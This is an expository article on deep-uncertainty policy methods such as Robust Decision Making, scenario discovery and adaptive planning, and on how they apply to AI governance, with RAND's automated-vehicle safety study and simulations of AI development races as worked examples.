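# Deep-uncertainty methods in AI governance and strategy

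## What deep uncertainty is and how the methods work

Decision making under deep uncertainty is a branch of policy analysis for choices whose consequences nobody can forecast with confidence. Its practitioners test a proposed policy against many possible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and set out in advance which signs will prompt a change in policy. The methods developed in defence, water management, flood protection and transport. Governments, research institutes and companies now apply parts of them to artificial intelligence.

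The standard definition comes from *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an overview of the field from the RAND Corporation, the American research institute where much of the work began. Under this definition, deep uncertainty exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the model of how the main forces in a system interact, the probabilities of the uncertain quantities, and the value of the possible outcomes. AI policy has examples of all three.

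People disagree, for example, about which model describes what happens once AI systems do most of the work of AI research. In one model, each generation of systems speeds up the development of the next, and progress keeps accelerating. In another, the supply of chips, the time experiments take and the slowness of human institutions limit the pace. These models differ in structure, so they can't be reconciled by adjusting a number.

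People who share a model can still disagree about probabilities. Two specialists may agree on the steps by which an advanced AI system could escape human control, yet one puts the chance at well under one percent and the other at above ten percent. They have no record of past cases to settle the disagreement.

Even if people agreed on all the facts, they would still disagree about values. A government considering whether to delay the release of a powerful model has to weigh earlier medical advances against a small chance of very large harm, and cheaper services for consumers against lost wages for some workers. People weigh these benefits and harms differently, and more research will not settle the disagreement.

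In a comment on *Managing deep uncertainty*, an essay by Jan Kwakkel of Delft University of Technology, a reader objects that people often call a problem deeply uncertain when they have simply not tried hard enough to agree. Kwakkel concedes part of this. He replies that decisions that look only a few days or weeks ahead in a stable setting seldom qualify, and that most hard problems mix deeply uncertain factors with others that ordinary risk analysis can handle. The same holds for AI, where forecasting can handle the electricity use of a planned data centre but probably not the effect of its models on employment in fifteen years.

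### Predicting first, or testing first

Most quantitative policy analysis follows a sequence that *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls "predict-then-act". Analysts use the evidence to form a best estimate of the future, then recommend the policy that does best if that estimate is right. This works when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, the parties to a decision either argue over the forecast instead of the policy or settle on a policy that fails if the forecast is wrong.

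The alternative is to reverse the usual order and start with one or more policies. Analysts calculate how each policy performs under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, then look for what separates the futures in which it succeeds from those in which it fails. A typical question is what someone would have to believe to choose option B over option A.

A dispute over terrorism insurance in the United States shows how much the order can matter. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress created a federal guarantee for very large losses. When renewal came up in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. They had to make an assumption about how a future Congress would treat uninsured owners after an attack, and chose to assume it would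 pay them nothing. RAND instead let the compensation vary from 0 to 100 percent of uninsured losses and ran its model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. Whether the guarantee saved money depended mostly on two of these, the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The guarantee saved taxpayers money over a wide range of both. The agencies' answer depended on the assumption of zero compensation, which many people thought unrealistic, and almost any other assumption about compensation would have reversed it. Congress renewed the programme. Lempert and colleagues credit the analysis with a significant part in the debate, though this is RAND's own judgment of its influence.

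These methods also let the parties keep their different views of the world, as long as they accept the same course of action. Kwakkel remarks in his exchange with the reader that it does no harm if they accept it for different reasons.

### Origins and purpose

The approach began at RAND in the 1980s with an argument about combat simulations. When a British task force sailed for the Falklands in 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models provided insight, not predictions. In 1993 the RAND researcher Steven Bankes gave that answer a proper basis with exploratory modelling, which means running a model many times under different assumptions to see what could follow from each, without treating any run as a forecast. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) based long-term policy analysis on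 this method, asking which actions today fit long-term interests rather than what the future will bring. Adaptive planning developed partly through a RAND study of Dutch aviation infrastructure. As part of that study, *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* set out a process for adjusting policy over time, and Warren Walker, Kwakkel and others at Delft developed the idea further. Annual meetings on deep uncertainty started at the World Bank in 2013. About 100 scientists and practitioners attended the third, in Delft in November 2015, where participants endorsed a new Society for Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty (Haasnoot, Lawrence and colleagues, 2016, *Report from the Third workshop on Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*). RAND's Pardee Center, which RAND (2025) describes as a laboratory for new methods in the field, continues the work.

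Robert Lempert of RAND, the society's first president, restated the purpose of the methods in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert 2025). The title refers to the past 75 years of unprecedented growth in human activity and its effects on the planet, and Lempert argues that some transformation of society is now inevitable. He says this transformation is sure to surprise both experts and decision makers, and that advice in the form of predictions can then undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. He wants analysts to focus on "informing good decisions rather than making good predictions" by using several models, learning, and working out solutions together with officials and the public. On this view, an analysis is incomplete if the people who must decide took no part in it, however many simulations it contains. Lempert does not conclude that people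 should rely less on experts. In *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (Lempert 2025), an essay from November of that year, he counts disruptive technologies among the causes of the upheaval and warns that unaided intuition will fail.

### The steps of Robust Decision Making

Robust Decision Making (RDM) is RAND's method for testing candidate policies across many simulated futures, finding where they fail, and revising them. A water plan from southern California illustrates the steps well because Lempert and colleagues give the numbers at each stage.

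In 2005, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in a region that was changing from farmland to suburbs, adopted a long-range plan to raise groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled water use by 600 percent. The plan did not account for climate change, and in 2007 RAND helped the agency reassess it.

The work starts with a framing exercise called XLRM, in which the parties sort what they know and want into four categories, one for each letter. The table shows these categories for the water plan and for an invented AI case where a government is designing licences for advanced AI models.

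| | Meaning | Water plan | Licences for AI models (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Uncertainties outside the decision maker's control | Future climate, cost of imported water, success of the recycling programme | Pace of AI progress, behaviour of foreign developers |
| L | Levers, the actions available | Recycling, groundwater replenishment, storage, help for consumers to save water | Which models need a licence, what tests they must pass |
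| R | Relationships that link actions and uncertainties to results | A computer model of the region's water system | A model of how rules affect development, accidents and benefits |
| M | Measures of success | Cost of supply plus cost of shortages | Harm avoided, benefits delayed, cost of compliance |

An AI study is likely to have the most trouble with the R row. Hydrologists have usable models of rivers and aquifers, but nobody has an equally tested model of how a licensing rule changes AI developers' behavior. An analyst would have to build several rival models or use expert judgment instead.

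Analysts next run the model over a scenario ensemble, the set of futures against which they test a policy. They choose combinations of assumptions that cover the whole range of each uncertain factor, including extreme combinations that a forecaster would leave out. For the water agency, RAND displayed the 2005 plan's results in a sample of 200 cases. The agency had defined failure as a total cost at least 20 percent above the best estimate behind the original plan. By that standard, the plan failed in 120 of the 200 cases. This does not mean the plan had a 60 percent chance of failure, because the count does not show that the cases are equally likely.

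In the next step, scenario discovery, analysts search the ensemble for combinations of conditions under which the policy fails. In the water study, three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and only when they occurred together. The plan failed when precipitation fell by 10 percent or more, the share of rain seeping into the aquifers dropped by 3 percent or more, and climate change hit imported supplies harder than expected. Otherwise it did reasonably well. A manager can remember and debate this description much more easily than 200 points on a chart.

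The usual tool for the search is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, explain it with an example that has two uncertain factors and 110 model runs, 30 of which are of interest (failures, say). PRIM first draws a box around all 110 runs. It then tries shaving a thin slice off each side, removes the slice whose loss most raises the share of failures in the box, and repeats. This produces a series of shrinking boxes, and the analyst picks one. Coverage is the fraction of all failures that the box contains, and density is the fraction of runs in the box that are failures. The starting box has full coverage but a density of only 27 percent (30 of 110). As the box shrinks, density tends to rise and coverage to fall. The analyst also wants the box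 to be defined by few conditions, so that people can understand it.

The rule for removing slices can change the answer. One of the two factors in the example has only three possible values, so removing one value discards a large block of runs. A rule based only on the concentration of failures in the remaining runs removes such a block and loses 5 of the 30 failures. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen get better boxes by dividing the gain in concentration by the number of runs removed, which favours thinner cuts. PRIM also has trouble with failures that lie along a diagonal, where a little more of one factor makes up for a little less of another, because the sides of its boxes run parallel to the axes. Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) nonetheless describe PRIM as the predominant algorithm in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*. They tested a newer method that can cut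 at an angle and found that it did not outperform the established ones.

Once the parties know where a policy fails, they revise it and run the ensemble again. RAND kept the near-term actions of the 2005 water plan but added a check every five years. If the gap between projected supply and demand exceeded a set size, the agency would take corrective action. This reduced the number of failing cases from about 120 to about 30 without increasing the agency's initial spending.

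In the last step, the analysts present the trade-offs to the decision-makers. RAND showed the agency a range of plans, some fixed and some adaptive, with the number of cases in which each failed. Adopting every near-term improvement at once would have removed almost all of the failures found in the analysis, but it was also the hardest option to carry out. RAND had ranked the plans by difficulty because it lacked good cost figures. The agency chose the adaptive plan with extra recycling and more storage of surplus water, which failed in 25 cases. The managers used their own judgment rather than a formula, and decided that the remaining failures did not justify the further effort. If they had decided otherwise, they could have gone back to the framing exercise and started another round.

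### Robustness criteria

Analysts need to define "robust" before they can count successes. Kwakkel offers two definitions. Under the first, a plan is robust if deep uncertainty has little effect on its expected performance. Under the second, it is robust if it leaves little cause for regret however the future turns out. A reader points out that a government could make an economy very stable by driving it into stagnation, and Kwakkel agrees that stability is worthless unless the results are also good.

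A robustness criterion is the rule that turns a policy's results across the ensemble into a verdict. Several of them use regret, the gap between a policy's result in a given future and the result of the best available policy in that future. If the best policy would have scored 10 and the chosen one scores 7, the regret is 3. The main criteria are these:

- Best worst case (Wald): choose the policy whose poorest result in any future is the highest.
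- Smallest maximum regret (Savage): choose the policy whose largest regret in any future is the lowest.
- Weighted extremes (Hurwicz): choose the policy with the highest weighted average of its best and worst results, where the weight expresses the decision maker's optimism.
- Equal weights (Laplace): treat all futures as equally likely and choose the policy with the highest average.
- Most futures (the domain criterion): choose the policy that performs best in the largest number of futures.
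- Robust satisficing: choose the policy that gives acceptable results over the widest range of futures.

RDM studies often use some form of the last two, applied to either results or regret. Since the criteria can rank the same policies differently, the choice belongs in the framing exercise, before anyone has seen which policy it favours. Some analysts also apply a criterion across several rival sets of probabilities instead of across single futures. Whether the methods can ever do without probabilities altogether is disputed.

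Policy documents seldom name a criterion. More often they recommend a low-regret option, a policy that its supporters expect to have small downsides in every future considered and to help in several. Some call it a "no-regrets" policy, which overstates what most such policies can deliver.

### Adaptive plans

The water plan, with its five-yearly check, is a simple adaptive plan: it sets the first steps now and specifies in advance what would cause the plan to change, and how. *Dynamic Adaptive Planning (DAP)* (Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel, 2019) gives the fullest procedure. Planners first set goals, choose initial actions and write down the conditions that must hold for those actions to succeed. Then they ask how each condition might fail. They act immediately to address likely failures, and may protect the plan against uncertain ones or try to influence events to make them less likely.

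Planners monitor the uncertainty that remains. A signpost is an observable quantity or event that they watch for evidence of which future is unfolding. A trigger is the signpost value at which a prepared action should begin. Walker and colleagues sort these actions by how much they change the plan. Some defend the plan without changing it, some correct it, and some take advantage of an unexpected opportunity. If events have undermined the plan's goals or basic assumptions, planners reassess the whole plan.

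They illustrate this with a deliberately simplified version of Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, which faces competition from other hubs, noise limits, and doubt about whether air travel will keep growing. Under the adaptive plan, the airport uses its existing runways more efficiently and quietly, pays for noise insulation in nearby buildings, and designs a new runway and terminal, but builds neither until conditions warrant it. The planners also replaced a goal that assumed growth in aviation with the goal of retaining market share, which makes sense even if the market shrinks.

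Drawing up the runway designs early costs money that the airport may never recover, but it shortens the lead time, which is the time needed to detect a signal, decide, and put a response in place. An airport's lead time can be several years. If a trigger leaves less than the lead time, the response will come too late to prevent the harm, even if everyone watches the right signpost.

### Three levels of application

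Building a simulation model suitable for a full RDM study costs more than many organisations can spend. A full study is worthwhile mainly when the uncertainty is deep, the decision maker has many possible actions, and the system is too complicated for experts to foresee the results unaided. Work on AI therefore often uses only parts of the method, and how far its claims of robustness can be trusted depends on which parts it uses.

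Full computation means running a simulation model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions and systematically searching the results for failures. Another analyst can check a claim of robustness at this level by rerunning the model, widening the ranges of the assumptions, and looking for futures that overturn the result. The weak point is the model, because any errors in it affect every run.

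Many organisations instead use a few written scenarios and ask experts to judge how each policy would fare in them. One example is *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which first developed its AI scenarios in 2023. Officials across government have used them to stress-test policies. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built its own AI scenarios from desk research, consultations with specialists, and ideas from earlier projects at RAND and elsewhere. Written scenarios can include politics, public mood and institutional failure, which are hard to put into equations, and they are easy enough to redo when the technology changes. But a policy that does well in all four or five scenarios has been tested only in cases their writers chose, which leave out most combinations of conditions. These tests also rely on experts' scores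 instead of a model.

Other documents contain adaptive triggers with no model behind them. In a frontier AI safety policy, for example, a developer publishes rules that link dangerous capabilities of its models to required safeguards. The policy has signposts (capability tests) and prepared responses, but usually no ensemble, so nobody has simulated whether the safeguards would arrive in time or what would happen if the tests missed a capability. Such a policy may still be sensible, and a company can adopt one long before anyone has a credible model of the risk. The case for it then depends on separate evidence for the choice of signpost, the trigger level and the lead time.

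## When to allow automated vehicles: RAND's simulation of 500 futures

*The Enemy of Good*, by Kalra and Groves (2017), is the clearest full-computation study of an AI policy question. It examines how safe automated vehicles should be before consumers may use them on public roads. At the time, developers were running small test fleets with a human ready to take over, and the federal guidelines were voluntary. More than 37,000 people had died on American roads in 2016. Kalra took up the question because policymakers kept asking her, according to Said (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*. Groves helped run RAND's centre for water and climate resilience.

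RAND compared three policies. One allows automated vehicles once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. The other two wait until the vehicles are 75 or 90 percent safer, which some people would call nearly perfect. Early release replaces human drivers sooner and lets developers learn from many more miles of driving, but some people will die in crashes that a later, better car would have avoided.

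### The model and its inputs

In the terms of the XLRM exercise, the levers are the three thresholds and the measure of success is the number of road deaths. The relationships come from a simple model that Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, documented separately. In outline, its core fits on one line:

deaths in a year = total miles × [(1 − s) × h + s × a]

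Here s is the share of miles that automated vehicles drive, h is the death rate per mile in human-driven cars, and a is the death rate per mile in automated ones. Adding up the years gives a total to set against a future without automated vehicles. Few AI questions offer relationships this simple, and governments already count miles and deaths. The difficulty lies in choosing the inputs, which are:

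- how fast travel would grow without automated vehicles
- how the safety of human-driven cars changes
- when automated vehicles arrive and how much of the driving they take over
- whether they lead people to travel more
- how safe they are at first and how quickly they improve
- whether cars already on the road can receive later improvements

The model takes the user's hypothesis for each of these, rather than a forecast, and calculates the resulting deaths. Kalra and Groves ran it over 500 futures with different trends for automated and conventional cars to compare the policies. They also put a version online, RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Scenario Explorer* (2017), where anyone can define a future and see how many deaths result.

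### Results in the short and long term

Over the long term, waiting never saved lives. *The Enemy of Good* reports that death tolls were about equal in the futures most favorable to waiting, and that in some others waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. RAND's press release, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), says that the 10 percent threshold could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. The near-term results were less uniform, and RAND's summary for general readers, *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), says that early release saved more lives in "most" futures.

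The 10 percent policy did at least as well as the others in every long-term future, so choosing it for the long term doesn't require a robustness criterion. It has zero regret in every such future, the best worst case, and the highest average whatever probabilities are assigned to the futures. Two officials who disagree about the pace of progress should therefore still pick the same policy. Decision theorists call this dominance, and it is uncommon. No plan dominated in the southern California water study, because the plan that failed least was also the hardest to carry out. Dominance holds only for the futures in the ensemble and the measure used, in this case total deaths. The 10 percent policy would no longer dominate if the ensemble included even one future in which waiting saves lives.

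In the near term, the choice of criterion matters again. Early release ranks first under the domain criterion because it does best in the largest number of futures. Under smallest maximum regret, the ranking depends on how many extra people die in the exceptional futures compared with how many die elsewhere because of waiting, not on the number of futures in each group.

The model's inputs suggest how exceptions could arise. If automated cars are 10 percent safer per mile but so convenient that their owners travel 20 percent more, deaths from that travel rise by 8 percent (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). A government that waited would avoid the increase for a while. Waiting could also be better if the cars can't be upgraded, because an early buyer might still be riding in a car that is only 10 percent safer when a much safer one is on sale.

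RAND's summary works through two examples, one for early release and one for waiting.

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Automated cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10 percent better than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect from | 2035 | 2040 |
| Years until they drive 80 percent of miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

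Early release saves 520,000 more lives than waiting, and nearly all of that advantage comes from starting adoption 20 years earlier. Early release also speeds up learning on the road, but this makes the cars nearly perfect only five years sooner. A simplified version of the calculation separates the two effects. It assumes 37,000 deaths a year without automated vehicles, steady improvement in the early cars, and adoption that rises in a straight line to 80 percent and stays there. It counts "nearly perfect" as 90 percent safer. Early release then saves about 780,000 lives by 2070, and waiting saves about 400,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, which allow for growth in travel, but the ratio between them is almost the same. If the early cars took until 2040 to become 90 percent safer, early release would save only about 17,000 fewer lives.

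The result depends heavily on how long the wait lasts. In the same simplified calculation, nearly perfect cars that go on sale in 2026 and spread at the faster pace save about as many lives as the 10 percent safer cars introduced in 2020. If they go on sale in 2025, waiting saves slightly more lives. This fits the finding in *The Enemy of Good* that the policies perform about equally when safety improves rapidly without widespread deployment. Kalra and Groves judged that condition implausible. Their conclusion depends on this judgment as much as on the 500 runs, because simulation can't establish how quickly engineers will improve a car that few people are using.

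### How well the assumptions hold

Kalra and Groves made this judgment because the software that drives these cars improves with experience of different roads, weather and traffic, and small test fleets gain that experience slowly. In *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (Mozes, 2017), Groves said that nearly perfect vehicles may be extremely difficult to achieve without widespread deployment, while existing development methods should be enough to produce vehicles that are safer than humans on average.

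Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association told Mozes that the analysis was "deeply speculative". He expected a mix of automated and conventional cars for decades and noted that nobody agreed on how to measure the safety of an automated vehicle or compare it with a human driver. His objection to the forecasting is weak, because the study explored many rates of adoption without predicting any of them, and in RAND's own example automated vehicles take 40 years to reach 80 percent of miles driven. His point about measurement is much stronger, because each of the three policies requires a regulator to know when a car has crossed the safety threshold. Kalra conceded to Said that "no one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety."

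Of the three policies, the 10 percent policy is the most affected by this difficulty. American drivers cause about one death per 74 million miles, according to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024). At that rate, a fleet that was 10 percent safer would have to drive roughly 20 billion miles, and cause a few hundred deaths, before its record could show the improvement. A fleet that was 90 percent safer could show that it was safer than human drivers within a few hundred million miles. According to *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016), 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to complete a long enough test without a fatality, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. The 10 percent policy therefore requires evidence that only large-scale deployment can supply. Regulators would have to rely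 on less direct evidence, such as minor crashes and simulations, and could approve a car that was more dangerous than a human driver.

The choice of human baseline can also change the comparison by much more than 10 percent. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. A new automated car in fair weather on city streets has an easier job than the average driver, who may be in a 12-year-old car, in snow or on a dangerous secondary road. A car might also beat the national average by 10 percent entirely because it has automatic emergency braking, while its computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". They cite data on early users of one automation feature, whose adjusted crash rate was 11 percent higher with the feature on than off, even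 though the cars did much better overall than the average American vehicle.

Public reaction could reverse the result. In the model, the user sets the pace of adoption, and crashes do not change it. Groves warned that if the public was unprepared for the first deaths, the technology might go "on ice for 20 years". A freeze of that length would erase the entire head start in RAND's example. If it also left buyers more suspicious than a later release would have, early release would save fewer lives than waiting. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash could produce the greatest loss of life over time, and said in RAND's summary that the right answer probably lies "somewhere in between" the average human driver and near perfection. This position is more cautious than the study's headline result because it accounts for backlash, which the model omits.

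Koopman and Widen report research from 2018 in which people found automated vehicles tolerable at four to five times the safety of a human driver, while broad acceptance required a hundredfold improvement. A car that is 75 percent safer has a quarter of the human death rate, so it is four times as safe and only just tolerable by this standard. Even the 90 percent policy, at ten times the safety of a human driver, falls well short of broad acceptance. Stated preferences don't reliably predict what people will do once a service is cheap and familiar, but they are a reason not to treat the backlash as a remote possibility.

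Groves also told Said that the modelling left out hacking by terrorists. Koopman and Widen raise the wider problem of failures that affect many cars at once. When every car runs the same software, all of them benefit from each improvement, but a bad update or a power cut that darkens traffic signals can cause problems for hundreds of them on the same day. Multiplying miles by an average death rate does not readily account for such an event. An analyst could add it as another uncertain input, but nobody has a good basis for setting its range.

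Measuring success by total deaths, as the study does, is a moral choice as well as a technical one. Kalra and Groves acknowledge this in a passage that the blog post *Rand's AV Study* (2017) reproduces. They call the case for early release sensible "from a utilitarian standpoint" but add that society may not accept it. Koopman and Widen give examples where a lower total would satisfy almost nobody. In one, deaths fall by half but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote another researcher's case of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. A European Commission report of 2020 concluded that no category of road user should face a higher risk, even if the overall risk falls. If Kalra and Groves had counted pedestrian deaths as a second measure, early release might no longer have dominated, and the parties would have had to decide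 how much extra danger to pedestrians a lower total could justify.

RAND's study can also be criticised for the policies it left out. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, argue that talk of lives saved by driverless cars crowds out other ways to save them. They are criticising the wider campaign for the technology, including an investor's use of RAND's work. They favour the Safe System approach, which holds road designers responsible for deaths and relies on measures such as roundabouts, barriers and lower speeds. Minnesota adopted it, and road deaths there fell by 40 percent over ten years. Kalra and Groves did let the safety of conventional cars vary, so their futures can include such improvements. But they compared only thresholds for allowing automated vehicles, and the best of these may still be a worse use of public effort than rebuilding junctions. Safer roads would also reduce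 the number of lives that depend on the choice of threshold.

While Kalra was working on the study, her husband was president of Nuro, which develops automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that neither he nor his companies influenced the report. RAND paid for the work from its own income and gifts from supporters. The published model and online explorer are a better safeguard than the disclosure, because critics can use them to test the result themselves.

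### The record in 2025 and 2026

Driverless cars now have a safety record to compare with these assumptions. In October 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless ride-hailing company, reported 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, along with fewer airbag deployments, fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and no deaths. *Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026) describes the data as among the most extensive public evidence on the safety of self-driving vehicles. Measured by serious-injury crashes, Waymo's cars have passed the strictest of the three thresholds. Serious injuries are far more common than deaths, so researchers can detect a difference in them much sooner, but deaths may not have fallen by the same percentage.

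The long-term result depends on Kalra and Groves's judgment that cars could not plausibly become nearly perfect quickly without widespread deployment. This record weakens that judgment, because Waymo reached its figure with a ride-hailing fleet that accounts for a tiny share of American driving, far from the mass consumer market in RAND's example. But its cars learned on public roads with paying passengers, so the record doesn't show that testing alone would have been enough. Waymo's progress wasn't quick either, since the report came eight years after the study. A ride-hailing company can also choose where its cars operate, whereas a car sold to the public has to drive wherever its owner wants to go.

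An automated test vehicle killed someone in 2018, years earlier than the average human death rate would suggest, but the technology was not shelved. *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (Congressional Research Service, July 2025) describes several companies testing and deploying automated vehicles on American roads. Koopman points out in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that public fear persists. A worse crash or a fleet-wide failure could still provoke the backlash that Groves feared.

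American road deaths fell 6.7 percent in 2025 to 36,640, according to federal estimates reported by Traffic Technology Today. That is close to the 2016 figure, so the toll that automated vehicles might reduce is about as large as it was when Kalra and Groves wrote. Their example assumed that consumers could buy automated cars from 2020, which proved too early. But the slow spread they assumed looks more realistic than the optimists' view that automated vehicles will displace most human driving by 2030. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* questions that view, partly because most such forecasts come from people with a financial interest.

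Waymo's path also suggests an option that none of the three thresholds captures. A regulator could allow a limited service in a few places, collect its crash data, and permit expansion only as the evidence improves. This adaptive plan would use crash rates as signposts and agreed levels as triggers for widening, holding or withdrawing permission. It would shorten the delay that leads to so many deaths in RAND's futures, while exposing fewer people to a car whose safety nobody could yet establish. It would also need comparable data from every operator. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (April 2026), a study for the District of Columbia's transport department (DDOT), found that cities, states and operators were still asking for consistent data reporting and that federal and state rules still needed to be coordinated.

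## Computer models of AI races and AI regulation

RAND used a simple formula for road deaths, but no formula that simple describes how companies, governments and the public will respond to much more capable AI. Researchers have modeled parts of this problem, but their models mostly show what could happen under different assumptions. No published study appears to have applied the full RDM procedure to policies for advanced AI.

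### Reddel's proposal for a full study

Max Reddel, a specialist in AI governance, outlined such a study in *Rebooting AI Governance* (2023). He would start with an agent-based model, which gives each simulated actor its own goals and rules, lets the actors interact, and shows what patterns result. Epidemiologists use such models to follow an infection through a population whose members differ in age, health and contacts. In Reddel's example about existential risk, the agents are developers, national regulators, international bodies, the public and the AI systems themselves. His suggestions fit the XLRM categories as follows:

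| | Examples from Reddel's proposal |
|---|---|
| X (uncertainties) | Speed of a sudden gain in capability, number of secret laboratories, computing power needed to run human-level AI, public willingness to push back |
| L (levers) | Licences for developers, audits, monitoring of the chip supply chain, chips that save snapshots of a model, spending on safety research |
| R (relationships) | Rules for how developers pursue breakthroughs, how regulators react, how public pressure builds, and how AI systems behave as they become more autonomous |
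| M (measures) | Harm from AI systems, resilience to a rapid takeoff, pace of progress, cost of compliance, international cooperation on safety |

In one run, a developer might make a sudden breakthrough, its rivals cut safety work to catch up, and the regulator tighten its licences a year later. The analyst would repeat the run with thousands of other combinations of the X factors and with different levers.

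RAND picked its three vehicle policies by hand, whereas Reddel wants an algorithm to search for policies, each combining several levers at particular strengths. The algorithm starts with a varied population of policies, keeps those with the best trade-offs, recombines and alters them, and repeats. It ends with a set of Pareto-optimal policies, which can't improve on one measure without getting worse on another. Suppose policy A leads to two accidents and a three-year delay in benefits, B leads to three accidents and a one-year delay, and C leads to three accidents and a two-year delay. A and B are Pareto-optimal, but C is not, because B is just as safe and faster.

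Reddel would first find the futures with the worst results and search for policies in each of them. He would then test those policies over tens of thousands of other futures, since a policy tuned to one kind of disaster may do badly in another. His criterion is robust satisficing, and stakeholders would choose among the remaining trade-offs.

Reddel called his examples very rough and preliminary, and told a commenter that he knew of no earlier use of the framework for AI governance. The R row would be the hardest part here too, because an analyst can easily vary the number of secret laboratories from zero to twenty, but someone has to write the rules for what a secret laboratory does and how its rivals react when they suspect it exists.

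### Simulated races between developers

The closest existing models come from The Anh Han of Teesside University and his co-authors, who use evolutionary game theory. In this approach, simulated players tend to copy players who earn more instead of working out the best strategy, so successful strategies spread.

The baseline model comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two teams race through development rounds towards supremacy in some field of AI. Each round brings a small benefit, which the teams share in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A safe team gives up some of its payoff in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team avoids this loss and moves at a higher speed, s, but it may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. The probability of disaster rises with the team's share of unsafe rounds, reaching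 p if the team is never safe. The model represents regulation only as a chance that unsafe work is detected, in which case the team earns nothing that round.

Players can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means they start safe and then copy the rival's previous move. When the race is short, the prize outweighs everything else, and two inequalities describe the outcome.

The first shows which behaviour is better for the teams as a group. If both teams are unsafe, they finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. Their average payoff per round is therefore s × (1 − p) times that of two safe teams. Safety is better for the group when s × (1 − p) is less than 1, that is, when p > 1 − 1/s.

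The second shows which behaviour spreads. Against one safe and one unsafe rival, a safe team wins half a prize in total, because it ties with the safe rival and loses to the unsafe one. An unsafe team wins one and a half prizes, does so s times as fast, and again keeps them with probability 1 − p. Safety has the advantage only when 3s × (1 − p) is less than 1, or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

For unsafe teams that move 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries lie at 33 and 78 percent:

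| Maximum risk of disaster (p) | Better for the group | Spreads by imitation | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33 percent ("innovation zone") | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful |
| 33 to 78 percent ("dilemma zone") | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
| Above 78 percent ("compliance zone") | Safe | Safe | None |

The advice changes when the prize is far off. Players then care more about the benefit from each round, and safe strategies usually dominate, even in some low-risk cases where the group would gain from moving faster. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators in those low-risk cases should encourage risk-taking and monitor less. With a prize of 10,000 and a benefit of 4 per round, this applies to races of more than about 10,000 rounds. A regulator would need to know the level of risk and whether the race is short or long, two of the questions AI experts disagree about most.

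Han and colleagues vary the speed advantage, the risk, the length of the race, the chance of detection, the number of teams, and how strongly players imitate success. With more than two teams in a short race, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. They call their results robust because the main pattern holds under many of these changes. In RDM, though, robustness is a property of a policy. The 2019 model shows the conditions under which regulation helps, but does not score any particular rule across all the conditions it covers.

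The model also defines "social welfare" narrowly, as the average payoff of the racing teams. In one version, a disaster hurts all the teams instead of only the one that caused it, but the average still excludes people outside the race. If it included them, unsafe development would be better for society in fewer cases, and enforcing safety would do harm in fewer cases.

### Sanctions, rewards and commitments

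*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up, comes closer to testing policies. It adds safe players who give up some of their own speed to respond to their rivals' conduct. Some slow down unsafe rivals, for example by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them. Others speed up safe rivals by sharing knowledge or staff.

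Sanctions reduce unsafe development in the dilemma zone even when they slow the punisher as much as the target. In the extreme case, both teams come to a halt, nobody wins the prize, and safety gains the advantage throughout the zone. But sanctions that slow the target a lot and the punisher only a little also suppress unsafe development in the innovation zone, where the group would be better off with unsafe development. Rewards don't have this side effect, but they only work if they speed up the recipient more than they slow the giver. If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, a reward that slows the giver by 1.5 units and speeds up the recipient by 3 lowers the risk level at which rewarders have the advantage over unsafe teams from 78 to 44 percent.

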